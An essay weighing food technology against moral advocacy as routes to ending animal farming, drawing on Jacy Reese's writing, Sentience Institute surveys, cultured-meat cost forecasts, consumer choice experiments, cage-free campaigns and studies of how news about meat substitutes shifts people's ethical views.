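# Food technology or moral advocacy: which route to ending animal farming deserves the next resource

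## The choice, and Jacy Reese's answer to it

The American animal advocate Jacy Reese wrote in Quillette's *Why It's Time to End Factory Farming* (2018) that more than 100 billion farmed animals are alive at any moment, that about 93 per cent of them are chickens and fish, and that over 90 per cent live on large industrial farms. People who want to end animal farming have two broad routes: they can fund the development of foods that replace animal products (food technology), or work to change attitudes, norms, company policies and laws for the sake of animals (moral advocacy). Most of them would be glad to see both succeed, but they disagree about where the next donation or working year should go when it could serve either.

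### The two routes

Food technologists work on two kinds of product. One is plant-based meat, which imitates the taste and texture of meat with plant ingredients. In The Verge's *These are the technology advances that could end animal farming*, a 2018 interview, Reese described the main machine, an extruder, as a long tube that uses pressure and temperature changes to stretch plant protein and water into something with the texture of muscle. Much of the remaining work is finding the right plant. The company Just, for example, based its egg substitute on a mung bean that sets like scrambled egg.

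Producers grow cultured meat, also called cultivated, clean, cell-based or lab-grown meat, from animal cells without raising and slaughtering an animal. They take a small sample of cells from a living animal, turn these into muscle and fat cells, and feed them in a tank called a bioreactor. The feed contains sugar, nutrients and growth factors, the compounds that prompt cells to multiply. Producers started with minced meat because it needs much less structure than a steak, which requires a scaffold for the cells to cling to. Mark Post, a physiologist at Maastricht University, served a cultured burger to food critics in London in August 2013, as The New Republic's *The Future of Meat Is Vegan* recounts. Reese called growth factors the hard part, because the food industry had no ready supply of them. Scale was the other obstacle. Tissue engineers had learned their trade in medicine, where very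 small quantities at very high prices are acceptable, but mince has to be produced in bulk and sold at a much lower price.

Moral advocacy is more varied. It includes undercover investigations of farms, protests, leaflets that ask people to change their diets, campaigns to make restaurant chains improve the treatment of their chickens, and ballot measures such as California's Proposition 12. Voters passed that measure in November 2018, and it sets minimum space for hens, breeding pigs and veal calves. The larger aim of many of these efforts is to expand the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a society takes into account. Advocates who use the term usually hold that past societies widened the circle from the clan to the nation and then, imperfectly, to all of humanity, and that farmed animals should come next.

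Kelly Witwicki and Jacy Reese (now Jacy Reese Anthis) launched the Sentience Institute in 2017 to study how advocates can get people to extend moral concern to more beings. Both came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to look for where money and effort do the most good. The think tank's first finished project was a long list of disputed questions in animal advocacy, with the evidence on each side. One entry is titled "Social change vs. food technology".

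### A thousand dollars and a tissue engineer

In that entry the Sentience Institute asks whether advocates should put their effort into social change, which in its wording covers both activism and the "marketing of a new technology", or into inventing better substitutes for animal products, by means such as mechanical and tissue engineering. Under this wording, an advertising campaign for a plant-based burger counts as social change, and only the laboratory and factory work counts as technology development. Social change here is therefore a little broader than moral advocacy, since a company can market a burger on taste without mentioning animals.

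The institute asked its questions about marginal resources, which are small extra amounts of money or labour, such as a new donation of $1,000. The value of such a resource depends on what it adds to the money and labour that others already supply. Someone may therefore believe that no society will give up farmed meat until a cheap substitute exists, and still think that the next $1,000 should go to a campaign against cages, because investors are already paying for the substitute.

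Not everyone faces this dilemma. The institute points out that a graduate with a degree in tissue engineering is clearly better suited to food technology than to advocacy. That training is scarce in cultured-meat laboratories and of no special use at a protest. The choice is real for donors, who can fund either route, and nearly as real for graduates with general skills in management, writing or fundraising, whom either kind of employer might hire.

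The institute's list of arguments includes private money on both sides. Companies expect to profit from better substitutes, so the work may go ahead without donors, which favours social change. But a donor who funds early research may attract investors who would never give to an advocacy group, which favours technology. The two points conflict less than they seem to, because firms will pay for a product that is close to sale but may neglect basic research whose benefits they cannot keep to themselves. The case for spending the $1,000 on technology therefore depends heavily on which of these it would fund.

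The institute also lists reasons to doubt that either route can get far enough. One argument for technology is that societies gained from bringing more people into the moral circle, for instance through the economic growth that followed women's empowerment or through less violence between ethnic groups. Including chickens and fish would bring the powerful no such benefit, so the circle may stop expanding before it reaches them. The case for advocacy draws on the history of genetically modified food, which suggests that even a finished product may need public acceptance. Developers expected rapid adoption, but public opposition and regulation kept the food out of major markets, including Europe.

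### What fifteen researchers thought

Anthis (2017), in *Effective Animal Advocacy Researcher Survey June 2017*, reported what people in the field thought of these arguments. The institute surveyed 21 people, and 15 replied. They answered on a scale from 0 to 10, where, for this question, 0 meant that social change was much more effective at the margin, 5 meant that the two were equal, and 10 meant that food technology was much more effective. Respondents had to imagine a single anonymous gift of $1,000, assume that some organisation was ready to use it for any tactic, and judge each approach by its best examples.

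The mean answer was 5.0. Weighting the answers by respondents' self-rated confidence raised the mean to 5.4, a lean towards technology in the band Anthis labelled weak. By contrast, on the question of whether to change institutions or individuals, where 0 stood for institutions, the mean was 2.3, or 2.0 with weighting, and at least 80 per cent of respondents took the institutional side.

A mean of 5.0 may come from fifteen people who consider the routes equally good, or from two camps whose answers cancel out. It also reflects the margin in June 2017, given what donors and investors were spending then, so it is weak evidence about the margin after years of further spending. Donors who hoped to rely on an expert consensus did not have one.

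The institute chose the 21 people based on its estimate of how much time each had spent thinking critically about the questions. Most did research in effective altruism or animal advocacy, and the rest led nonprofits. Anthis admitted that the institute might have unintentionally chosen people who shared its views. It had considered asking researchers to nominate one another but decided that the benefit would not justify the time they would spend. In a later note, the Sentience Institute suggested that a better survey might ask for people's independent views or have them assess each piece of evidence separately. These doubts weaken the 2.3 more than the 5.0, because a small, like-minded panel can easily agree, and this one did not agree about technology. The preference for institutional work persisted in Rethink Priorities' *Animal Advocacy Strategy Forum 2023 Summary*, where participants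 favoured work on businesses (35 per cent) and governments (26 per cent).

### Reese's forecast

Reese's book "The End of Animal Farming" came out in November 2018. It contains both a forecast and advice for advocates, and readers have often conflated the two.

Reese forecast that animal farming will end by about 2100. In the book he offered this as speculation, writing that "by 2100 all forms of animal farming will seem outdated and barbaric", in a passage that appears in Vice's *Jacy Reese Thinks Technology and Ethics Will See the End of Animal Farming*. He was blunter with his publisher, saying in Beacon Broadside's *A Q&A with Jacy Reese Anthis* (2018) that "we're on track to end animal farming by 2100". These claims differ, since an industry can seem barbaric to most people and carry on for decades. Reese connected them by conjecturing that once farming had shrunk by 99 per cent, people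 would turn against the last 1 per cent on moral grounds. For a talk at Harvard Law School, he divided the process into four stages, which he named Foundation, Revolution, Stigmatization and Follow-Through.

Reese's main reason for confidence was that animal farming wastes feed. A farmed animal uses most of its feed to breathe, move and grow bones and hair, so ten calories of feed yield at most about one calorie of meat, and ten grams of plant protein yield at most two grams of animal protein. In Quillette he called this inefficiency the "ace in the hole" that would end animal farming even if humanity never found the moral strength to do so. He argued that cars replaced horses because they did the same job better, and that ridding New York's streets of manure was a by-product.

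The argument has a gap, because shoppers respond to prices rather than feed ratios. Livestock have always wasted most of what they eat, yet The New Republic reported that the average American ate more than 200 pounds of red meat and poultry in 2018, a record. Inefficiency can end animal farming only if someone makes a substitute that costs less, even when its price covers the factory, the energy and the cells' feed. Reese knew this would take time, and told The Verge that anyone who expected mass-market adoption of cultured meat within ten or even twenty years was probably too optimistic.

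### Reese's advice

A forecast of this kind is of very little use to a donor. If animal farming will end because it is wasteful, regardless of how people feel about animals, a gift to food technology can at most make that happen sooner. Reese's advice is separate from the forecast, and most of it concerns advocacy.

In *3 Big Changes We Need in the Farmed Animal Movement*, Reese asked advocates to shift more than half of what they spent on converting individuals into efforts to change governments, companies and social norms. He based his case partly on a gap between Americans' diets and their opinions. About 2 per cent of adults kept strictly to a vegetarian diet, but 47 per cent told the institute's pollsters that they supported a ban on slaughterhouses and 33 per cent a ban on animal farming. He also cited the British movement against slavery. Its boycott of West Indian sugar reached only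 some 4 to 6 per cent of the population, Witwicki told Vice, and it was the political campaign that ended slavery. In a TEDx talk, Reese described a protest over a restaurant chain's chickens, where a passer-by thanked him warmly but refused to join in because he was not a vegetarian, and years of "go vegan" had taught him that only vegetarians could object.

The poll is the weakest of these supports. In a largely admiring review, Current Affairs' *Can We End Animal Farming Forever?* (2018), the critic wondered what people had in mind when they endorsed a ban on slaughterhouses, which is a fair question in a country where nearly everyone eats meat. Still, the gap between opinion and diet suggests that a vote or a company policy demands less of people than changing their diet, and majorities in actual ballots on farm animal welfare suggest the same.

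Reese also advised advocates to keep a moral message when promoting the new foods. He wanted ethics to come first in most public writing, except in the trade press, although many advocates had come to think that price, taste and convenience would decide everything. He argued that the Hummer, a huge car, became shameful in many circles in the United States during the 2000s, and that personal taste stopped working as an excuse for owning one. If farmed meat went the same way, a shopper's feeling that cultured meat is unnatural would no longer matter much. He cited genetically modified food as a warning, since many people disliked it as a product of large firms seeking profit. He also argued that ending animal farming on moral grounds would make vast suffering less likely in the far future.

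These analogies don't test whether a moral message wins more support for cultured meat than a message about flavour. Reese's claim was about what influences institutions, and he conceded that price and taste may matter more than ethics when one person is deciding what to buy.

### What the reviewers disputed

Critics disagreed about which route *The End of Animal Farming* recommends. Kirkus Reviews described Reese as looking to social change, rather than new technologies, to end animal farming. The New Republic's critic called him a "techno-utopian optimist" whose heroes were scientists and entrepreneurs. Reese told The Verge that "Tech will be the cornerstone" but also that much of the progress comes from activism. Beacon Press's contents list would support either reading, with three chapters on the new foods followed by one on psychology and one on social change.

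Each critic was right about half of the book. Reese expected technology to do a large share of the work of ending animal farming, but his instructions to advocates were mostly about institutions and public morals. His closest answer to the $1,000 question was a remark, highlighted by The New Republic, that the technology's progress "seems fairly inevitable", so advocates must make sure people choose to eat the results. That leans towards social change but doesn't compare the two gifts.

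The New Republic's critic had a more serious complaint, that the book was too dispassionate to work. Reese proposed to replace one meat business with another and left capitalism alone, and the critic doubted that people would give up a familiar pleasure without shame or compassion to push them. This objection to the forecast is partly mistaken, because Reese hoped that nobody would have to give up meat. It is stronger if the substitutes remain noticeably worse or more expensive, but even then, Reese's own advice, which includes moral outrage and stigma, is much more emotional than his prose. The critic also objected that Reese gave a fish's suffering the same weight as a pig's, which matters for deciding which foods to replace first but hardly affects the choice of route.

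The Current Affairs critic accepted the institutional strategy but objected to the last part of the book, where Reese extends the moral circle to future robots and simulated minds, dismissing it as a thought experiment without evidence. A reader who agrees can reject this reason for the moral message and still accept Reese's others.

### Whether there is a choice at all

Many advocates reject the question. Reese said in The Last Word on Nothing's *The End of Animal Farming?* (2018) that animal farming will end through "a social and institutional and technological push", and on that view there is no point in asking which part matters most. The routes may also help each other, as when a welfare law raises the price of eggs and makes an egg substitute more competitive. And they overlap, since many people at food companies regard their work as advocacy, and a campaign to put a plant-based burger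 on a chain's menu could count as either.

Even if all of this is true, a donor must still decide where the $1,000 goes. If anything, the point about mutual help makes that decision more important. If a good substitute and a public willing to eat it each achieve little without the other, the next dollar should go to whichever lags behind, and the donor has to find out which that is. The blurry border between the two routes is not a great obstacle either, because there are clear cases on each side, such as a grant for research on growth factors (food technology) and a grant for a ballot measure on cages (moral advocacy). *Longtermism and animal farming trajectories*, a later post that Anthis edited, keeps the distinction and discusses whether the path to the end of farming is at present social or technological.

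Attention is scarce as well as money. According to *Is “Clean Meat” the Solution to Industrial Animal Farming?*, some advocates worried that cultured meat would prove "a dangerous distraction", which implies that it would draw attention away from other work. The Sentience Institute acknowledged that a movement may need people on both sides of its debates and that anyone can take a moderate position. A donor who agrees with the survey's 5.0 can reasonably split the gift. Job-seekers have less room to hedge, since they can't spend the same year at a cultured-meat company and on the ballot campaign, and much of what they learn in one job will be of little use in the other.

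## What each route has achieved so far

Advocates for farmed animals count three kinds of result: fewer animals on farms, better conditions for the animals there, and changes in public attitudes toward them. Each can happen without the others. A hen that moves from a cage to a barn has a better life, but the farmer may keep as many hens as before. Someone who tells a pollster that slaughterhouses should close may still buy chicken.

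Food technology aims to reduce the number of farmed animals, but sales alone don't show that it has done so. A plant-based burger spares an animal only if the buyer would otherwise have eaten meat. The same question applies to campaigns, since egg producers might have given up some cages without pressure.

### Cultured meat against the forecasts

In August 2017, Greig published *When will there be cost-competitive cultured animal products?* for Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends charities to donors. He estimated a 7.5 per cent chance that at least two of the three main kinds of minced meat (beef, chicken and pork) would have a competitively priced cultured alternative within five years, a 20 per cent chance within ten and a 55 per cent chance within twenty. For whole cuts such as steak, his estimates over the same periods were 1, 5 and 30 per cent.

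The five-year mark passed in August 2022 without such a product. Greig had given it only a 7.5 per cent chance, so the miss hardly counts against him. The ten-year mark falls in August 2027, and in late 2026 the industry's supporters still expect equal prices to come from larger factories. His 20 per cent chance for that date now looks a little high, but he still thought failure more likely than success.

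People in the industry made much worse forecasts. Participants at a 2008 symposium reportedly expected cultured meat to match the price of European beef between 2013 and 2018. In 2015 Mark Post, who made the first cultured burger, expected competitive mince in seven to ten years if production grew enough. Bruce Friedrich, the founder of the Good Food Institute, a nonprofit that promotes alternatives to meat, told Animal Charity Evaluators in 2016 that it would take about a decade to match conventional meat. Greig discounted such dates because optimists are the ones who start companies and early dates attract reporters and funders. The only outsider he could find, an anonymous tissue engineer with 18 years in the field, said in 2015 that competitive prices were unlikely within 10 to 15 years without a major breakthrough, and has been right so far.

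A larger tally, *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, supports the same conclusion. Last updated in January 2022, it covers 90 predictions about cultured meat reaching the market, all for dates that had passed. Ten came true, and the other 80 were too optimistic.

The number of farmed animals that cultured meat spares depends more on the tonnage sold than on reaching a first sale. The paid forecasters in Rethink Priorities' *Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050* gave a 54 per cent chance that annual sales would stay below 100,000 tonnes through 2051. That tonnage is about 0.03 per cent of the 346 million tonnes of meat, excluding seafood, that farmers produced in 2018. Manheim (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050"*, judged the method sound but the framing too pessimistic, partly because the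 forecasters left out luxury products. A luxury market might keep companies in business long enough to grow, but it would spare very few animals in the meantime.

### Why the growth medium matters so much

Greig cites a 2014 calculation by two academics, Van der Weele and Tramper, of the cost of growth medium, the liquid that feeds the cells. At one euro a litre, which they took as the lowest possible price, the medium alone would cost at least €8 per kilogram of meat, implying about eight litres per kilogram. That was more than the price of minced beef, for which American shoppers were paying the equivalent of about €7.20 per kilogram when Greig wrote. At medium prices that Van der Weele and Tramper called "not extreme", the medium would cost €391 per kilogram of meat.

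Producers can find cheaper ingredients, above all growth factors, or grow the cells more densely so that each litre yields more meat. Greig thought the academics might have been too pessimistic about density. An earlier consultancy estimate from 2008 had put the total cost of cultured meat at about €3.50 a kilogram, but it was based on the assumptions that medium would become some twenty times cheaper at scale and that growth factors would cost almost nothing. A leading figure in a cultured-meat consortium had also paid for the estimate.

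The cost of cultivated meat has fallen a long way since 2013. *Will cultivated meat soon compete on price?* (Bambridge-Sutton, 2026) reports the consultancy Arthur D. Little's view that growth medium and other inputs have become much cheaper and that specialist suppliers have appeared. Mosa Meat announced that it had cut costs by a factor of 100,000 since the 2013 burger, which cost €250,000 for 142 grams. From this, Friedrich (2026), in *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic*, calculated a present cost of around €8 a pound (nearly €18 a kilogram). Wildtype, which grows salmon, says its inputs cost under $10 a pound.

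These are the companies' own figures for production costs, and a shop price must also cover distribution and the retailer's margin. Friedrich also quotes an analyst who reviewed five companies' cost studies and concluded that their present cells and media could match animal meat on cost "if produced in commercial-scale facilities". That conclusion depends on facilities that, for the most part, don't exist.

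### Closures, approvals and bans

Building factories takes money, but investment has dried up since its 2021 peak, when companies making alternatives to animal protein raised more than $5 billion, according to The Week's *Decline of the lab-grown meat industry* (2026). Believer Meats, a prominent producer, has gone out of business, and Harvey's *Upside Foods eyes factory of defunct cultivated-protein peer Believer Meats* (2026) reported in June that a competitor was interested in its empty plant. Friedrich blames scarce capital, slow regulators and the ordinary troubles of running a company, and insists that the science is sound. If he is right, as he may well be, the industry lacks money for factories, and a donor with $1,000 can do very little about that.

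Singapore approved a cultured steak from Aleph Farms in 2026. The company hopes to have it in restaurants in 2027 (Chakraborty, 2026, *Aleph Farms to launch cultivated steak in Singapore after regulatory approval*). The European Union has not approved any cultured meat for sale.

A handful of American states have gone further and banned cultivated meat. Florida was the first, in 2024, and its law covers manufacture and distribution as well as sale, as the National Agricultural Law Center's *Eleventh Circuit Takes Up Florida's Ban on Cell Cultured Meat* explains. Upside Foods, which grows chicken from cells, argued that federal poultry law overrides the ban, but a federal appeals court disagreed on 23 March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Florida’s Lab-Grown Meat Ban Survives Upside Foods’ Appeal* (2026) quotes the judge's comparison with state bans on foie gras and horsemeat, which also forbid a whole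 product rather than regulate its ingredients. The ruling only denied Upside's request to block the law temporarily, and WUSF's *Federal appeals court upholds Florida’s ban on lab-grown meat* (2026) notes that the wider case continues. For now, cultivated meat couldn't be sold in Florida even if it matched the price of chicken.

### Whether equal price, taste and convenience would be enough

Much of the spending on food technology is based on the idea that most people will give up animal meat once a substitute matches it on price, taste and convenience. Plant-based meat is already sold in shops and restaurants, so it can be used to test this idea.

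Van Loo, Caputo and Lusk ran a choice experiment with more than 1,800 American consumers. Participants said which they would buy from a menu of one beef burger, two plant-based burgers and a cultured one, at varying prices. At equal prices, 72 per cent chose the farmed beef. Beef kept a majority even when the alternatives cost half as much. Peacock (2023), in *Price-, Taste-, and Convenience-Competitive Plant-Based Meat Would Not Currently Replace Meat*, reports that, in the same study, assurances about taste combined with information on how producers make each burger raised the alternatives' combined share from about 19 to 27 per cent.

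Nobody in such an experiment pays or eats, and this can mislead in two directions. People tend to imagine themselves more virtuous than they are. In one comparison that Peacock cites, 59 per cent of the meals people picked hypothetically were meat-free, against 36 per cent of the meals actually sold. But participants may also not believe the premise. When a Canadian researcher stated that all the burgers on the menu tasted the same, only 8 per cent of respondents believed it. Their answers reflect their distrust of the substitute, and people who had eaten a good one for years might choose differently.

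Wording matters too. In a survey that offered only two options and mentioned equal nutrition, 45 per cent of Swedes preferred plant-based meat, while another experiment put the Swedish figure at 11 per cent. Peacock therefore set the hypothetical results beside real purchases:

| Setting | Kind of choice | Share taking the plant-based option |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian consumers, burgers of supposedly equal taste | Hypothetical | 25% |
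| US grocery shoppers, Beyond Burger or beef | Hypothetical | 22% |
| Meat eaters in 27 countries, two options only | Hypothetical | 41% |
| Ikea hot dogs worldwide, 2019 | Sales | about 8% |
| Burger King, sample of 350 restaurants | Sales | about 15% |
| Umami Burger, first six weeks | Sales | about 20% |
| Burritos in a Los Angeles university dining hall | Meals served | 26% |

Sales figures overstate how much meat the substitutes replace, because some buyers would not have bought meat anyway. Burger King's beef burger sales "had not fallen as a result" of its new plant-based burger. The clearest evidence of this problem comes from a dining hall at the University of California, Los Angeles, where staff prepared all the food and students paid for a whole term's meals in advance, so price hardly affected their choices. When plant-based mince from Impossible Foods joined the burrito menu,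 26 per cent of the burritos served contained it. But the vegetable burrito's share fell from 15 to 7 per cent, so the new product took some of its share from another meatless dish.

The new mince made up 11.4 per cent of main dishes, and the share of beef dishes fell by about 3 percentage points, whether Peacock compared the hall with its own past or with two other halls. But he also found that the hall had gained thousands of meals while its neighbours had lost thousands, which suggests that students who liked the new dish had moved to the hall and some beef eaters had moved to the others. Across all three halls combined, beef's share fell by 0.3 percentage points. Even that fall can't be attributed entirely to the product, because the university had also run advertising, lessons on the environment and carbon labels.

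Peacock found little evidence that cutting the price of plant-based meat or changing its placement in stores does more to reduce meat sales. In two studies of American grocery sales, the largest estimate was that a 10 per cent cut in the price of plant-based meat would lower pork sales by about 1 per cent. Most of the other effects were close to zero, and the studies differed on which meats would sell more and which would sell less. In a study of 108 grocery stores, moving plant-based products into the meat aisle increased their sales but did not reduce meat sales.

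Peacock's conclusion that most present-day consumers would go on eating mainly animal meat seems right for the products on sale when he wrote. It is less secure for better substitutes. The dining-hall study compared plant-based mince with steak and shredded beef, and no study offered a product that diners knew from experience to be as good as meat. Cultured meat might also win over people who will never accept pea protein. Peacock limited his claim to current consumers, whose habits and norms could change.

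### Hens, pledges and courtrooms

Advocates have been most successful at improving animals' living conditions. They press restaurant chains and supermarkets to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs, and then to keep that pledge. In 2015 about 7 per cent of American laying hens lived outside cages. By 2021 more than a third did, or over 100 million birds, and the share in France and Italy had roughly doubled over the same years. The Humane League, a charity that runs such campaigns, estimated that companies had met 85 per cent of the pledges that fell due by 2020. The charity has an interest in reporting a high figure, but the hen counts also suggest that many companies kept their pledges.

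Some of this would have happened without the campaigns, but a fivefold rise in six years is hard to explain without them, because shoppers could already buy cage-free eggs and mostly didn't. The campaigns took an estimated 60 per cent of the money that effectiveness-minded donors gave to animal advocacy. They have improved conditions for a very large number of birds but have not been shown to reduce the number of eggs people eat.

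Laws can bind companies that never made a pledge, but opponents can challenge them in court. California's Proposition 12 has survived so far. *Prop 12 lawsuit survives key ruling* (Neeley, 2026) reported in July that a federal court had dismissed most of the pork company Triumph Foods' claims, though the case continues. In Arizona, a judge struck down a cage-free rule issued by the state's agriculture department. *Judge axes Arizona's cage-free egg rule* (Fischer, 2026) reported in November that the judge had rejected the department's claim to such broad authority. Advocates who persuade an agency to issue a rule may therefore still need legislators or voters to approve it.

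Attempts to change individual diets have achieved much less. A 2018 review of surveys found that about 1 per cent of Americans called themselves vegetarian and also reported eating no meat. Another 2 to 6 per cent called themselves vegetarian but reported eating meat, so trials that rely on what people say they have eaten may be unreliable. The Los Angeles experiment avoided that problem by counting meals. It combined persuasion with an attractive substitute, so the small fall in beef is a poor result for both routes.

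### What people mean when they back a ban

The 47 per cent support for a slaughterhouse ban that Reese cited to advocates came from an October 2017 poll. Anthis (2017), in *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017*, questioned 1,094 American adults, balanced to match the census. In the same poll, 49 per cent agreed that "I support a ban on the factory farming of animals". Both figures leave out people with no opinion. With them included, support was about 43 per cent for the slaughterhouse ban and 42 per cent for the factory farming ban.

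More than 97 per cent of the same respondents agreed that eating animals is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them what to choose, which is hard to reconcile with the result above. Animal Charity Evaluators pointed out the contradiction, though it noted that the statement combines two ideas. Researchers at Oklahoma State University repeated the poll in January 2018 and got similar results. They also asked supporters of a slaughterhouse ban whether they had known that it would leave them unable to eat meat. About 73 per cent said yes, and counting only those people, roughly a third of the sample still supported a ban. That figure may be too high, because it is easy to say yes to such a question and awkward to admit having endorsed something by mistake.

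In 2022 researchers at Rethink Priorities reworded the survey question about a ban on slaughterhouses. The new version presented the ban as a proposal from members of Congress, explained what a slaughterhouse is, and gave an argument from each side. Participants read that supporters think killing animals is wrong, and that opponents think people have a right to eat meat and present practices are humane. Support fell to 20 per cent. Among participants who also had to explain their answer, it was 8 per cent. A larger survey of 2,698 people, who all had to give reasons, found 16 per cent in favour and 68 per cent opposed.

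The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the drop from 47 per cent came from the definition, the counter-argument or the mention of Congress. Only the request for reasons had a comparison group, and with 350 people in each group, the estimates of 20 and 8 per cent are rough. Still, it is fairly clear that many people who agree that slaughterhouses should be abolished are expressing unease about how animals are treated, and that they withdraw their support once they have to think about losing meat.

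Anthis replied that no wording is neutral. In a 2021 survey he had also given both sides, but described the ban as a move to plant-based and cultured foods that would reduce harm to humans and animals. The average answer was 4.12 on a six-point scale, leaning towards a ban on all animal farming. His reply is fair, and useful to campaigners, since it suggests that people find a ban easier to accept when it comes with alternative foods. But it doesn't make the 47 per cent figure a reliable forecast of how people would vote.

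Votes are better evidence of public support. In 2022 about 37 per cent of Swiss voters supported a ban on factory farming after the meat industry had publicly made its case against it. In Sioux Falls, South Dakota, 48 per cent backed a ban on new slaughterhouses within the city, but the organisers were residents who didn't want one nearby and had no objection to slaughter elsewhere.

Even a poll question that exaggerates support can reveal a change in attitudes if pollsters keep asking it in the same way. The Sentience Institute asked Americans the same question about banning slaughterhouses in 2017 and in its next two published rounds, and support was 47, 45 and 49 per cent. Opinion on this question barely moved over those years, while the share of hens outside cages rose steeply.

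## How each route affects the other

Supporters of food technology often hope that it will change moral views as well as reduce the number of farmed animals. They expect people who have stopped eating animals to find it easier to care about them. If so, a grant for research on growth factors would also help change attitudes toward animals, as a moral campaign aims to do. Moral advocates, in turn, hope that a public that objects to slaughter will adopt the new foods sooner.

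### Eating animals and denying them minds

The technologists' hope draws on research into what psychologists call the meat paradox, which is that most people enjoy meat but disapprove of harming animals. Some ease the conflict by giving up meat. Others decide that the animals feel little or matter little, which lets them keep eating meat.

Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, gave 108 people either dried beef or dried nuts and then asked them about animals. The beef eaters felt less obligation to show moral concern for animals in general and gave a cow a lower moral status. Thinking of an animal as food may have a similar effect, even when people eat no meat. Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011) tested 80 people and found that they thought an animal was less able to suffer when they saw it as food. Whether the animal was killed,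 and whether humans were responsible, made no such difference.

The pattern also appears across species. *Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2011) had 63 people rate 32 animals and found that the more edible an animal seemed, the less mind they attributed to it (correlation −0.42). In another of the paper's studies, people attributed less mind to animals if they expected to eat meat soon. *Revisiting The Motivated Denial Of Mind To Animals Used For Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the research and again found this motivated denial, though some results were weaker than in the original.

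So eating animals probably does lower people's opinion of them, but this doesn't show that giving up meat raises it. The participants who ate nuts in the 2010 study hadn't given up meat, and they answered soon after eating. A proper test would follow people who gave up meat because of price or health and see whether they objected to slaughter some years later.

Bratanova's result also suggests that people who eat cultured beef might go on classifying cows as food, while people who live on pea protein would have no reason to.

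### Reading about a substitute

A narrower study from the Sentience Institute tested how news about the technology affects people who still eat meat. Harris (2020), in *The Effects of Animal-Free Food Technology Awareness on Animal Farming Opposition*, registered the plan in advance and recruited Americans online. Each participant read one article of about 230 words on cultured meat, a plant-based meat that closely imitates animal meat, simple plant foods such as pulses and mushrooms, or the use of mobile-phone data to prevent traffic jams. All three food articles contained the same remarks about the harms of livestock farming.

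Participants then answered five questions that together measured their opposition to animal farming. Three were about bans on animal farming, factory farming and slaughterhouses. The other two were about whether they would join a demonstration and whether the food industry's use of animals made them uncomfortable.

Among the 1,502 people in the final sample, those who had read about either new technology scored 0.17 points lower than the rest, equivalent to one reader in six moving a full point towards accepting animal farming. Harris calls the scale a five-point one, but the survey scored answers from 1 to 7, which makes the drop smaller relative to the scale. The standardised difference was 0.08, below the usual threshold for even a "small" effect. Reading about either technology lowered scores by about the same amount, and the article on simple plant foods had no effect.

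Harris suggests readers may have relaxed because they thought technology would solve the problem anyway. Denial of animal minds is a less likely explanation, since the articles didn't change how much mind people attributed to animals. A third possibility is that cultured meat makes ordinary meat look wholesome by comparison. In an experiment Harris cites, people who had read about cultured meat rated the naturalness of traditional meat at 73 out of 100, compared with 54 among those who had read about organic meat. But reading about organic meat may have made traditional meat seem less natural, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of cultured meat.

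The result surprised the institute, and most of its predictions failed or were inconclusive, so wishful analysis is less of a worry. The experiment's design limits what it can show, because participants read a single favourable article and answered at once, and most already knew something about these foods. The result is also hard to reconcile with the 2021 survey in which Anthis described a ban as a move to new foods and respondents leaned towards supporting it. But that survey had no comparison group, and describing a ban is different from telling people that scientists are working on a substitute. The randomised experiment is therefore better evidence of the effect of news.

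### A model of convenient beliefs

Economists have a reason to expect the opposite of what Harris found. In Freitas-Groff, Macdonald and Vivalt (2024), in *The Impact of New Products on Ethical Beliefs*, a consumer decides how much meat, *c*, to eat by maximising

*U(c) − pc − ωxc*

Here *U(c)* is the enjoyment, *p* the price, *x* the harm the consumer believes farming does, and *ω* the strength of the consumer's guilt. Before eating, the consumer has some freedom to choose what to believe. A true belief leads to better decisions, but a belief in great harm makes each meal less pleasant. If *k* is the weight on deciding well, then raising the believed harm by a small amount *ε* costs the consumer

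*(1 − k)ωc\*ε*

where *c\** is the amount of meat the consumer expects to eat. The cost is proportional to *c\**, so someone who expects to eat half as much meat pays half as much for facing the facts. A good substitute lowers *c\** and with it the temptation to believe that pigs are fine. A substitute that the consumer would never buy changes nothing.

To test this, Freitas-Groff and colleagues surveyed 6,000 Americans chosen to represent the population. Everyone read about the growth of meat eating and its problems. Then 80 per cent read about a cultured meatball, 10 per cent about a plant-based one and 10 per cent about a conventional one. Half of the cultured-meat group also saw comments from earlier participants who had called the product "disgusting" and "unnatural". Nearly everyone then watched a 90-second undercover film from a pig farm that supplied Walmart, and answered questions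 about ethics. Some answers had real consequences, such as how much of a possible $20 bonus to give to a farmed-animal charity.

People who had read two paragraphs about cultured meat agreed less that eating vegetarian food is morally preferable, by 0.24 points on a five-point scale. Donations didn't change detectably, and neither did views in the plant-based group, though that group had only about 600 people. In a second survey a month later, which 81 per cent of the sample answered, the average effects on beliefs had largely lasted.

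Freitas-Groff and colleagues suspect a backlash. Nearly 40 per cent of those who read about cultured meat had no interest in it at all, yet most said they would eat it. Such people may have read the news as a warning that someone would take their meat away, and defended eating it. Moral advocates can provoke a similar reaction. In another experiment that Harris cites, people who encountered a vegetarian credited animals with less mind than did people who encountered someone on a gluten-free diet.

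The more hopeful finding is weaker than the discouraging one. The researchers nudged some people to like cultured meat only by sparing them the nasty comments. These people believed slightly more strongly, by about 0.06 points, that farming harms animals. They differed by 0.04 points on whether vegetarian food is morally preferable, which could easily be chance. The paper gets its larger figures by scaling these differences up to a full point of extra enthusiasm, which assumes that the comments affected moral views only by making cultured meat less appealing. But the comments may also have made ordinary meat seem more natural, as in the organic-meat experiment.

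Other results are mixed. In an informal account of two earlier online experiments, Vivalt reported no effect on ethical views except among people who liked the product. Freitas-Groff and colleagues cite a French experiment in which students made fewer arguments for meat after learning about a substitute for foie gras. Many of those students may already have had doubts about foie gras that few people have about meatballs.

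The participants in these experiments had never tasted the new product, let alone eaten it for years. Meat eaters who only hear about a substitute still have to justify eating meat, and may resent the substitute as a threat. The model is about people who have already switched, who have less to justify and nothing more to give up, so the experiments can't refute it. But they are evidence against using publicity about cultured meat to change minds now. A donor can still pay for laboratory work, which needs no publicity, but should not count a moral benefit that nobody has yet measured.

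### When values help or block a product

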